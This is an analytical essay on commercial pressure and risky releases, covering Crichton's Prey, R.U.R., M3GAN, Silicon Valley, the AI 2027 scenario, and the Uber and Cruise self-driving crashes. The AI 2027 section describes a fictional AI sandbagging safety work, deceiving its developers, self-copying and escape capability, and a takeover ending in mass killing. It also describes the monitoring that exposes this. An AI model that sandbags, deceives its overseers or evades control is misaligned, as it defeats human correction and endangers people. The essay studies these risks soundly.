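Xymos wants particles that hold together in wind, but selection in the desert favours any that make more copies of themselves, however they do it. One of Jack's colleagues suspects that the swarms killed the rabbit so that their bacteria could grow in its body. Murphy compares this to a familiar mistake in machine learning, in which researchers choose a bad objective and the system optimises the wrong thing. The consequences are worse here because the swarms can multiply.

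Ricky and Julia released the swarm because their engineers could not solve the wind problem, and they wanted it to find a solution that nobody had thought of. They could hardly have had that benefit without the danger, because a process that can produce an unexpected solution can also produce other unexpected behaviour.

But engineers can still limit what an unpredictable system does. *Let Us Prey*, by the physician C. Christopher Hook, describes guidelines from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. The guidelines call for machines that cannot reproduce or even function in the natural environment, and for ways to detect and shut them down. Hook thinks Xymos could have avoided the disaster by following them, though no law required any company to do so. A swarm that could not reproduce might still have behaved in ways its makers did not expect, but it would eventually have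 worn out.

### Crichton's warning and his critics

In the novel's introduction, written under his own name, Crichton asks readers to take the danger seriously. He writes that nanotechnology, biotechnology and computing can all release things that copy themselves, with results that are impossible to know in advance. He sees this as a reason for caution rather than inaction, and hopes for strict international controls before such organisms exist.

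In the introduction, Crichton blames a general human habit, not investors or start-ups: people dismiss earlier mistakes as other people's stupidity. His examples include the policy of suppressing forest fires, the spread of modified genes into Mexican maize, and a lethal virus that Australian researchers created by accident. None of them depends on a company running out of money. Crichton thought this weakness was universal, so he would presumably have expected a government laboratory to go wrong too, just as Xymos does under commercial pressure.

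Reason's *Be Afraid* (2002) treats the book as another outburst against technological progress, which is unfair to Crichton's stated views. In the Q&A on his website, he says that society depends on science and that he would have died long ago if he had been born earlier. He also says that scientists will not listen to people who "scare the public with absurd risks", though several of his critics thought he had done this himself.

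Dyson objects on physical grounds that air is as thick to a very small object as molasses is to a human swimmer, and that a flyer's top speed is roughly proportional to its length. He calculates that a particle the size of a red blood cell could fly at most a tenth of an inch per second. Jack runs about 2,000 times faster, yet the swarms keep up with him. Such a particle also couldn't collect enough sunlight to power its flight, even if it wasted none. Machines that flew like a swarm of insects would have to be as big as insects.

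Crichton's account of how the swarm evolves also has a gap. Nanotechnology Now's *Don't let Crichton's Prey scare you* (2003) points out that the particles don't build their own offspring. Assemblers attached to bacteria build them, and Crichton never explains how a successful particle passes its improved program back to the assemblers. Without that step, new particles can't inherit the improvements, and the swarm cannot evolve. The particles also need gallium and arsenic for their electronics, and both are scarce in a desert.

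Hook agrees that emergent behaviour is real but does not accept that a swarm could go from solving problems like an ant colony to controlling human minds in a few weeks. In 2019, Murphy still found no scientific support for a leap from insect-like coordination to deliberate reasoning. Holt, who enjoyed the book, complained of "anything-goes" science that let Crichton justify each new twist by calling it emergent.

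Some critics still took the warning seriously. Dyson thought that the technical details did not matter in the end, because the danger lay in irresponsible use of biological knowledge. A review in The New Atlantis found Crichton's worries about nanotechnology deliberately overblown but agreed that the field might need regulation even at that early stage. It identified his villains as stupidity, greed and the reckless pursuit of power, and noted that his heroes are usually technical people. Publishers Weekly's *PREY* was the most direct about money, describing Xymos as taking considerable risks to meet deadlines caused by financial pressure.

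The book's effect on the public is less clear. The historian Patrick McCray (2013), in *Let Us Prey*, recalls that a film version was a regular topic at meetings on nanotechnology and society in 2005 and 2006, because people feared its effect on public opinion. The film never appeared. McCray also cites a 2004 study in which readers of *Prey* had more favourable views of nanotechnology. They may have held those views before choosing the book, so the study is weak evidence that the novel changed anyone's mind.

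### How believable Xymos is

The company's need for money is the most realistic part of the story. UPI (2002) reported in May from a conference meant to bring nanotechnology scientists and investors together. Richard Shanley, of the consulting firm Deloitte and Touche, said that venture capitalists usually wanted ten times their money within five years or five times within three. Nanotechnology could not yet provide such returns, which amount to about 58% and 71% a year. Shanley attributed the strict demands to the recent failure of so many internet companies. The military customer is also believable, since the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a $90 million Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies the same year.

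Dyson found Julia the most convincing thing in the book. He describes her as a capable, well-meaning woman who pushes ahead with a risky technology because she sees no other way to save the company from bankruptcy. Having a single company usually makes founders and managers cautious, but only while it is worth something.

Suppose a release has a 10% chance of a breakthrough worth $100 million and, independently, a 20% chance of a disaster that costs other people $500 million and bankrupts the company. A company already worth $100 million should refuse, because its expected value would fall to $88 million (0.8 × $110 million). A worthless company should accept, because its expected value would rise to $8 million (0.8 × $10 million). The expected harm to other people is $100 million in both cases. Julia's decision may therefore be reckless and still make financial sense for Xymos, which makes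 it more believable than if she were simply stupid.

The novel gives less support to the idea that investors demand unsafe releases. The hardest deadline comes from a customer, the Department of Defense, and the email gives the wind problem as the reason for the release. Investors are the audience for a hopeful video. The prospect of asking them for money surely adds to the pressure on Julia, but that is different from investors asking for the release. SuperSummary also describes her as cutting corners to stay ahead of competitors, but Crichton does little with this motive, and Julia tells Jack early on that Xymos is far ahead of everyone else in its field.

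Ricky's false account of the filters is also believable. Real companies have not been fully open after accidents, as when the robotaxi operator Cruise dealt with regulators in 2023. It is harder to believe that Ricky would withhold the code from Jack. Managers who lie to a regulator may hope to escape a penalty, but Ricky lies to the one man who might be able to save the project, while the swarm is still outside. A frightened manager might do this for a day, but Crichton needs it to continue after people have died, so he relies on the infection. The particles have taken over Julia, Ricky and others, so by the final chapters the people obstructing Jack are no longer acting for the company.

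The release plan is implausible. Xymos is counting on evolution to solve in weeks a problem that its engineers could not, and Nanotechnology Now finds it absurd that a company whose swarm could not cope with a breeze could redesign it to evolve in that time. A real company would more likely have tested thousands of variations in a computer simulation, which is cheaper and safer. It might also have asked for an extension, or shown the customer a carefully chosen test on a calm day.

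How much Julia and Ricky understood is less clear. Jack imagines an epitaph for the human race: "They didn't understand what they were doing." SuperSummary, however, reads the email as proof that Julia and Ricky were clever enough to see the danger and accepted it. Both can be true, because they knew the swarm was unpredictable, as Ricky had complained to Jack, but did not know what it would do. Anyone who releases a system they know to be unpredictable cannot fairly call the outcome an unforeseeable accident.

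Crichton also makes the people responsible suffer. Julia and Ricky die and the laboratory blows up, while most of the danger falls on their colleagues and Julia's own children. Owners protected by limited liability seldom suffer such harm. Julia would have had much less to fear from releasing the swarm if it had drifted towards a distant town instead of circling back to the laboratory.

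## R.U.R., M3GAN, Silicon Valley and AI 2027: other stories of AI companies

Xymos, the start-up in *Prey*, releases its swarm because it is about to lose its most important customer. Lack of money plays a much smaller part in four other stories about companies that build intelligent machines. One company has half a billion in its safe, and another has just signed a $100 million contract. The writers needed other reasons for a dangerous product to reach the world, and the reasons they chose show which motives they expected people to believe.

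### R.U.R.: a monopoly that won't slow down

The Czech writer Karel Čapek published *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in 1920, and the play gave English the word "robot". In the English stage version (1923), a company on a remote island manufactures artificial workers from a substance that behaves like living flesh. The Robots look human, but the engineer who designed them left out whatever a worker doesn't need, including pleasure and fear. Visitors see only parts of the factory because the process is a trade secret.

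The company in R.U.R. wants to sell as many Robots as it can. Busman, the business manager, boasts that a Robot costs $150 fully dressed, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. It costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, food included, and replaces two and a half workers. Any factory that doesn't buy Robots, he says, will go bust. R.U.R. has no competitor, but its customers compete with one another, and each must buy Robots because the others have.

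The general manager, Harry Domin, has grander aims. He expects Robots to make goods almost free within ten years and to end poverty and drudgery. Near the end, Alquist, the company's builder, says that the shareholders dream only of dividends and that those dividends are ruining mankind. Domin answers that he would not have done an hour's work for dividends. Nothing suggests he is lying, but he does as much damage as a greedy man would have.

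Ten years after the opening scene, governments have armed the Robots and used them in war. A newspaper reports that Robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, and that nobody in the world gave birth in the past week. Dr Gall, the head of research, tells Domin's wife, Helena, that universities have petitioned for limits on production because they fear that humanity will die out. The shareholders, "of course, won't hear of it", while governments want more soldiers and manufacturers are ordering "like mad". Nobody has dared to propose stopping production, because people find Robots too convenient and would stone whoever suggested it.

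This is the clearest case in the four works of investors insisting on an unsafe product, though the shareholders never appear and Gall deals with them in one sentence. Busman blames the customers instead. When the Robots revolt and surround the house, he says the cause is their number, which the managers never chose: "It's the demand that controls the output." This is a weak economic argument. Demand decides how many Robots R.U.R. can sell at a given price, but a company with no competitors sets the price. R.U.R. cut its costs by more than 98%, sold cheaply, and then treated the flood of orders as if it were outside its control. A company with rivals could argue that somebody else would fill the orders, but Domin could have stopped at any time. He also had warning, since he ordered a gunboat six months before the revolt, which he gave to Helena as an anniversary present. On the day he believes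 the revolt has failed, he announces new factories in every country, making Robots of different colours and languages that will hate one another.

One of the managers also deceives the others. Three years earlier, Gall had secretly altered a few hundred Robots to make them more human. Helena had begged him to, hoping that more human Robots would not hate people. Busman calculates that only one Robot in a million was altered and decides that it doesn't matter. But Radius, who leads the attack, has one of the altered brains, and a few hundred leaders may be enough for hundreds of millions of Robots. So a kind researcher with no commercial motive makes the change that turns a bad situation into a massacre.

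Domin's leverage over the Robots is the inventor's manuscript, which he keeps in a strong-box. Robots can't reproduce, and without the formula they can't manufacture more of themselves, so he expects them to beg for it. He has not told Helena this, because the men have hidden the revolt from her to spare her worry. That same morning she burns both copies, hoping to close the factory and save the human race. The men vote to trade the manuscript for safe passage off the island, and only then discover that she has burned it. Busman runs out to buy the Robots off with half a billion in banknotes and dies on the fence his colleagues have electrified. A year later Alquist is the last human alive, eight million Robots have worn out, and he can't recover the formula for them.

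Secrecy therefore harms everyone in turn. In R.U.R., it gave one company sole control over whether the world had Robots, a power no AI developer has in 2026. Domin could have used that control to limit production at any point in ten years, but he thought of it only as something to bargain with after the revolt.

### M3GAN: one test subject and a launch date

In the horror film *M3GAN* (2022), the Seattle toy company Funki sells electronic pets, and one of its competitors has brought out a cheaper imitation. David, who runs Funki, wants his roboticist Gemma to design a cheaper pet, but she has been secretly spending the company's money on M3GAN, a child-sized robot doll with artificial intelligence. When a laboratory test goes wrong and David discovers the project, he orders her to abandon it.

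David changes his mind when he sees M3GAN with Cady, Gemma's eight-year-old niece, whose parents have just died. The doll is so good with her that he expects it to put Funki far ahead of its rivals. He stopped the project for commercial reasons, and now he rushes it for the same reasons. He plans a launch in front of a live audience, and from then on the marketing department controls the date.

By that point M3GAN has had one regular user. Funki has not tested her with other families or had her examined by outsiders. The investors approve the release after watching her comfort Cady in a demonstration. Like the video that Xymos shows its investors, the demonstration is genuine but leaves out the conditions in which the product fails. M3GAN protects Cady from anything she judges to be a threat, but the room is full of friendly adults, so the demonstration cannot show how she responds to threats.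 Outside the room she kills a neighbour's dog, attacks a boy who bullies Cady and chases him into the path of a car, and then kills the neighbour. No one at Funki told M3GAN to kill, but no one had worked out what an instruction to protect a child might lead to.

Gemma could have stopped the release, but she has conflicts of interest. She designed the doll, her career depends on it, and M3GAN does much of the parenting that Gemma, as Cady's guardian, finds difficult. A company testing a medicine would not let the inventor be the guardian of the only patient. Two of Gemma's colleagues and Cady's therapist worry early on that the girl is becoming too attached, but none of them has any authority over the launch. When Gemma eventually tries to check M3GAN's video records, she finds the files corrupted or missing. She and the two colleagues decide to destroy the doll, but by then they can no longer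 do it quietly.

Kurt, David's assistant, has been stealing company data, including M3GAN's design. The theft plays no part in the decision to launch, but M3GAN uses it when she kills both men in a lift and stages the scene as a murder-suicide. In the sequel, *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), a defence contractor has built a military robot from the stolen design. Funki had treated the design as a valuable secret that a competitor might copy, but had not considered that a stranger might build something dangerous from it. That risk called for much stronger security.

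*M3GAN* is a light film, and it would be a mistake to rely on it too heavily, but the commercial half of its plot is surprisingly ordinary. David arranges things so that nobody has any reason to look for dangers before the launch, and he doesn't know of any to hide from the public.

### Silicon Valley: the founders who sabotage their own launch

In most such stories, the engineer who discovers the danger loses the argument. The comedy *Silicon Valley* ended in December 2019 with an episode in which the engineers win the argument but lose their company. Pied Piper, the series' start-up, has a $100 million contract with AT&T to provide a decentralised internet called PiperNet, and the launch would make the founders extremely rich.

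They find the danger by luck. Monica, a colleague, gives the chief executive, Richard, a framed picture of their text messages. Richard notices that a punctuation mistake he remembers making has disappeared. The messages were encrypted, so nothing should have been able to read them, let alone correct them. He spends the night looking for the cause and finds that PiperNet's artificial intelligence, which the company built to compress data, has become good enough to get round advanced encryption. Everyone who relied on encryption, including every bank, would lose its protection. No test would have caught this, because nobody had imagined that a compression program could do it.

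Gilfoyle, one of the engineers, argues that they must sabotage the launch, because cancelling it would leave a promising product for someone else to finish, while a public failure would put people off trying. Richard reluctantly agrees. Secrecy nearly ruins the plan when Gabe, a conscientious employee who has not been told that the fault is deliberate, finds the faulty code and repairs it. Dinesh, another engineer, had asked to be left out because he feared that his pride would make him save the product, but he ends up carrying the bad code up the stairs of a skyscraper. The code was supposed to disrupt satellite signals. Instead it brings thousands of rats into the streets of major cities, and Richard closes the company in disgrace.

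Founders in fiction very rarely give up the money, which fits their financial incentives. Pied Piper's owners, like those in the example of a $20 billion accident, would have borne almost none of the harm, so financially they should launch. Their refusal is believable because they would have to live in a world without privacy themselves, only a handful of people need to agree, and no competitor seems close to the same discovery. It also comes in the last episode. A series that needed its company the following year could hardly have destroyed it, and a horror film would lose its plot if the engineers cancelled the doll in time.

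Real companies can sometimes cancel an unsafe release and lose less than Pied Piper does. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds in September 2026, it had other models to sell, while Pied Piper has only PiperNet.

The sabotage is admirable but rather troubling. The founders deceive their staff, their investors and AT&T, and give nobody outside the group a chance to suggest a better solution. They also conceal a weakness in encryption that someone less scrupulous might find later, when banks and governments will be no better prepared. Ten years later, Richard is teaching technology ethics at Stanford. He tries to show a documentary crew the last copy of the program and can't find it. The journalist Josephine Wolff, writing in Slate, thought the episode treated technology ethics as a joke. The lost copy supports a kinder reading, that good intentions do little to keep a dangerous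 program secure.

### AI 2027: the danger of a model that nobody releases

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a story written as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. The story, published in April 2025, draws on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended it, while noting that nobody can know the future.

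AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the field. OpenBrain wants models that can do AI research so that they can help it build the next model before its American rivals and DeepCent, an invented Chinese company. At first, competition leads it to release products, and when several public models catch up with its own in early 2026, it releases a better one, Agent-1.

In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that the next model, Agent-2, could probably break into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped and wanted to. The company decides not to release it and presents this as responsible behaviour. It also wants Agent-2 for its own research, where the model triples the pace of progress on algorithms. Outsiders could not tell whether the company was being cautious or racing in private.

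In AI 2027, OpenBrain's secrecy fails to stop Chinese spies but shuts out people who might have objected to what the company is doing. The company's leaders, its security staff, the team that built Agent-2 and a few dozen American officials know what the model can do. So do the Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years, and they steal the model in February. Britain's AI safety institute doesn't know, because OpenBrain promised to share models with it before deployment but defined deployment as release outside the company. When the government requires security clearances, some employees with safety concerns lose their jobs because their superiors fear they will talk to outsiders.

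In July 2027, OpenBrain makes one more public release, Agent-3-mini, because its American rivals have brought out models nearly as good as its own from January. Outside evaluators receive the model a week before the launch and find that, after extra training on public data about biological weapons, it gives amateurs detailed and frighteningly good instructions for making one. OpenBrain launches it anyway, relying on safeguards that hold only while the model stays on the company's servers.

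The worst danger comes from Agent-4, which no customer ever uses. By September it is doing most of the company's research and running its computer security, and its aims no longer match its developers'. Researchers notice that it does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been using part of its ability to do that work badly. Tools that look for signs of deception inside the model also keep raising alarms. Neither clue is conclusive. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to an older model, but the managers hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

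In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends out subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain. *AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the more hopeful one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Outside experts question isolated copies about their past work, catch them contradicting one another, and collect enough evidence to shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English and speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

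OpenBrain loses its lead by December because of this caution. It can withstand the loss only because the President uses emergency powers to close the advanced projects of five American competitors and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In the version that goes well, then, the government first removes most of the domestic rivalry. OpenBrain eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the company's senior managers and a group of officials, who luckily use it fairly well. In the other version of *AI 2027*, the company presses on, the AI uses the race with China to argue for wider and wider deployment, and once it has enough robots it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

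Investors, one of the three possible causes this report considers, are almost absent from AI 2027. The scenario gives OpenBrain $35 billion of revenue and $40 billion of computing costs in 2026, so somebody must be covering the gap, yet no shareholder influences any decision. This is a weakness in a forecast about companies, though perhaps a deliberate one, since the authors think the contest with China would outweigh everything else. They also conclude that an international race will lead developers to cut corners, but the story can't be evidence for this because they assumed it when writing the story.

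Readers have questioned the hopeful ending in particular. One objection is that an AI clever enough to deceive its makers, and in charge of their security, would hardly let a committee cut off its memory. One of the authors replied online that this was a good objection, which he had already considered without changing the story. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but clumsy at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. He added that anyone who disagrees can treat the other ending as more likely.

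The assumption of a single leader has held up less well. The AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), notes that several companies were close together at the start of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind. It also changes the part in which OpenBrain discovers Agent-4's disloyalty and shuts it down. The closer rivals would matter a good deal, because a narrow gap leads to corner-cutting in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, and a month is half the lead OpenBrain had when its managers already thought it was too small to allow a pause.

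The forecast dates in AI 2027 have also moved. According to notes that Kokotajlo and colleagues added to the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers at every coding task was 2030. In July 2025 they pushed back their model's median by a year and a half, and in December they replaced a graph because they had generated its curve incorrectly. They still called 2027 a serious possibility.

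According to AI 2027, the events of 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long. At that speed, the nine months between Agent-2 and the committee's vote would last almost four years, in which a safety team could finish its tests, a regulator could notice the risks, and staff might not need to leak a memo. Much of the pressure on the scenario's managers comes from the pace of progress, so critics who doubt that pace also have reason to doubt that managers would face so much pressure.

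In 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox explain that it describes what the team thinks should happen and is not a revised forecast. In the plan, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of careful work. Multiple companies in several countries develop AI slowly under the agreement, instead of everyone relying on one company's committee to vote the right way. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen says that the world is instead on course for a "really scary status quo".

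### The makers of AI on film

These four works pay unusually close attention to companies. *Who makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023) examined the 142 most influential films about AI from 1920 to 2020 and found 116 AI researchers in 86 of them, only nine of whom (8%) were women. *M3GAN* came out too late for the study, but its Gemma would have been one of the few women.

In the remaining 56 films, about two in five, no AI researcher appears, so the audience never meets anyone who might have tested the machine more carefully or decided to wait. These films are of little use for thinking about decisions to release AI.

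Where researchers do appear, many fit the stereotype of the lone genius. The University of Cambridge's account of the study focuses on how this affects women, since people of all ages tend to associate exceptional intelligence with men. Cave adds that technologists such as Elon Musk have deliberately modelled themselves on film characters like Iron Man. Iron Man is Tony Stark, an inventor funded by his family firm, so he is more or less his own employer. Such a story leaves little room for the questions that matter in an ordinary company, such as who approves the budget or who can overrule the inventor. It may also flatter founders who would rather not be asked them. The study can't show whether investors believe this image, but a company that seems to depend on one irreplaceable genius is clearly harder for its directors to slow down.

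### What the stories leave out

Company directors barely exist in any of the four works. *R.U.R.* has shareholders and managers and nobody in between. *AI 2027* mentions OpenBrain's board only to compare it with the company's staff, who struggle to follow their AIs roughly as the board struggles to follow the company. The joke is good, and probably a fair criticism of some boards, but it lets *AI 2027* skip the people with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive. In *Silicon Valley* the founders destroy the company without asking anyone. This makes a better plot than a board meeting would, but it hides the difficulty that directors who share the founders' fears still have to answer to investors who have lost their money.

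Regulators do little better. Governments in *R.U.R.* are customers who want soldiers. In *AI 2027* the American government is also a customer, and starts supervising only after a newspaper tells the public what is going on. Funki, the toy company in *M3GAN*, apparently faces no toy safety rules, though American law requires independent laboratories to test children's products before sale. Those tests look for hazards like lead paint and small parts, and wouldn't have revealed the doll's hostility to the neighbours. But they would have taken time and involved someone outside the company.

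None of the companies in these stories ever speaks to an insurer. This omission is the least surprising, because insurance makes dull drama, but it may be the most misleading. An insurer that refuses to cover a product, or asks for test results first, can delay a launch without any engineer having to be brave. Stories need a decision that depends on one person's courage, so they leave out the routine checks that exist because courage is unreliable. Someone who knew the industry only from fiction would conclude that whistleblowers and saboteurs are the main safeguards. The leak in *AI 2027* matters so much largely because OpenBrain faces so few other checks.

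The harm in these stories also tends to be sudden. *R.U.R.* is a partial exception, since people stop having children before the Robots attack, but the massacre comes before anyone has to live with the consequences. *M3GAN* shows a much more plausible injury but does not develop it. Well before the killings, Cady turns to the doll instead of her aunt, and when Gemma separates them she becomes distraught and hits her. A real company could sell such a product for years. Sales would be excellent because children could not put the doll down, each family would see only its own child, and no single event would alert engineers to the problem.

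## Self-driving cars: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

A novelist can show the email in which managers plan a release, but outsiders rarely see such evidence about a real company. Two accidents involving self-driving cars are exceptions, because government investigators obtained the companies' data and internal accounts. On 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. Both companies were still improving their software when they used it around people who had not agreed to take part in a test.

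### The crash in Tempe

The timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not decide legal liability. Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own cameras, radar, laser sensors and driving software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was traveling at about 44 mph when Herzberg, 49, pushed a bicycle across the road 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

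The sensors picked her up 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software then classified her over and over again.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or standing still |
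| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

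Uber's software designers did not account for jaywalkers, although the company knew about the hazard. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the Board that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber also trained operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

The software did not place Herzberg in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold off braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity). The delay gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but no sound alerted the operator to the emergency when the delay began. After that second, the software could brake hard only if hard braking would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The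 alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The limits on braking probably mattered more than the pause. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. The engineers had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, more time than it had before impact. Without any pause, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked that hard instantly, it could in theory have stopped in just under 70 feet.

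The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path across the road with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars, agreed with Volvo which system should take priority, and kept both running. The conflict was a real engineering problem, but Uber could have solved it before testing on public roads.

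That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The Board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then simplified the recording with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person.

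### What the Board concluded

The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

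Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in the field. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. Uber therefore knew that operators used their phones, and during the same period it removed the second person from each car, who might have objected.

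People are bad at watching for rare failures, and they predictably pay less attention as automation improves and failures become rarer. The Uber operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

Secrecy played little part in the Uber case because regulators required little disclosure. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars with a person inside, and the federal government asked only for voluntary safety reports. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

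### The evidence of pressure at Uber

None of the Board's 19 findings concerns investors, rivals or Uber's chief executive. Uber said it cut the second operator so that it could run more test cars, which is the closest the official record comes to a motive. The other evidence of motive comes from journalists, most of whose sources were anonymous.

After becoming Uber's chief executive in 2017, Dara Khosrowshahi considered closing the self-driving unit but decided that Uber needed it, according to a New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018). The Arizona team still saw his planned visit in April 2018 as a critical chance to show progress. 12News, citing the same report, says the cars were struggling to reach Uber's target of 13 miles between human interventions. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, reported about 5,600 miles between interventions. Waymo's figure came from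 California and Uber's from Arizona, but different roads can hardly explain so large a gap. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, adds that Uber planned to open a driverless service in Arizona by December and had cut the second operator despite some employees' safety concerns.

The most detailed account is an investigation by Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal emails. In November 2017 a product manager asked engineers to allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. Together, the emails suggest that they did this to give the boss a smoother ride, but the engineers wrote that sudden manoeuvres could cause accidents if other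 drivers were not paying attention, so it was safer to rely on the operator. The Board's report also gives false alarms as the reason. Both motives may have played a part, since a car that brakes hard for shadows is dangerous as well as unpleasant to ride in. The cut to one operator is harder to explain by the demonstration, because Uber had made it by the end of October, before the product manager's request.

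Business Insider's sources also blamed the bonuses Uber paid for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had since abolished them. Uber's own safety report is stronger evidence, because the company had no reason to invent the weakness it admitted there. It conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Like its competitors, Uber had counted how far cars drove without human help, and an operator who knows this may hesitate to take the wheel.

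According to a transcript in Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Khosrowshahi told his staff he didn't think the article truly reflected what had gone on in the unit, but he also said, "We have screwed up."

Warnings did reach the unit's leaders. On 13 March, five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed seven executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* quotes his complaint that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. The Board counted 37 crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, about two a month, which supports "routinely". There is less support for his claim about the cause, because in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's, although some of the 25 rear-end collisions may have followed an unexpected stop by Uber's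 car. The executives had only five days to act on the email, but they had had five months to reconsider the decision on operators.

The unit's leaders were in much the same position as founders about to run out of money, with Khosrowshahi as the investor and a good ride as the milestone. There is less evidence of pressure from outside investors. A New York Times reporter told Cheddar that Uber executives called driverless cars "existential" because drivers' pay was a large part of the company's costs. But Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019) reports that when Uber prepared to sell shares to the public that year, it told investors in its prospectus to expect human drivers for the foreseeable future. The listing still went ahead. The evidence for pressure from the top of the company is therefore much stronger than the evidence for pressure from shareholders,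 and it links that pressure more firmly to the smooth ride and the mileage than to the crash. In 2020 Uber sold the unit to another developer, Aurora.

### What Cruise left out

At the time of the Tempe crash, Cruise still put two people in each test car, according to Fortune (2019). By October 2023 it was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. That month a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the software then misclassified the accident as a side-on collision and started to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her 20 feet and causing severe injuries.

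Cruise could fairly blame the Nissan's driver for the first impact, but its own software caused the dragging. Its staff had good evidence of the dragging that night. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024) says that the people Cruise sent to the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, including one of a trail of blood along the street. The next day Cruise briefed the mayor's office, California officials and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. It played, or tried to play, a video of the whole incident, but a poor connection kept some officials from seeing the end. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud, and told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

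Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why. Cruise says the lawyers interviewed 88 people, reviewed over 200,000 documents, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators in those briefings. IoT World Today quotes a passage in which the lawyers criticised the leadership for being "fixated" on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision. The finding on intent is believable, because a company that planned to hide the dragging would be unlikely to have started by playing the video of it.

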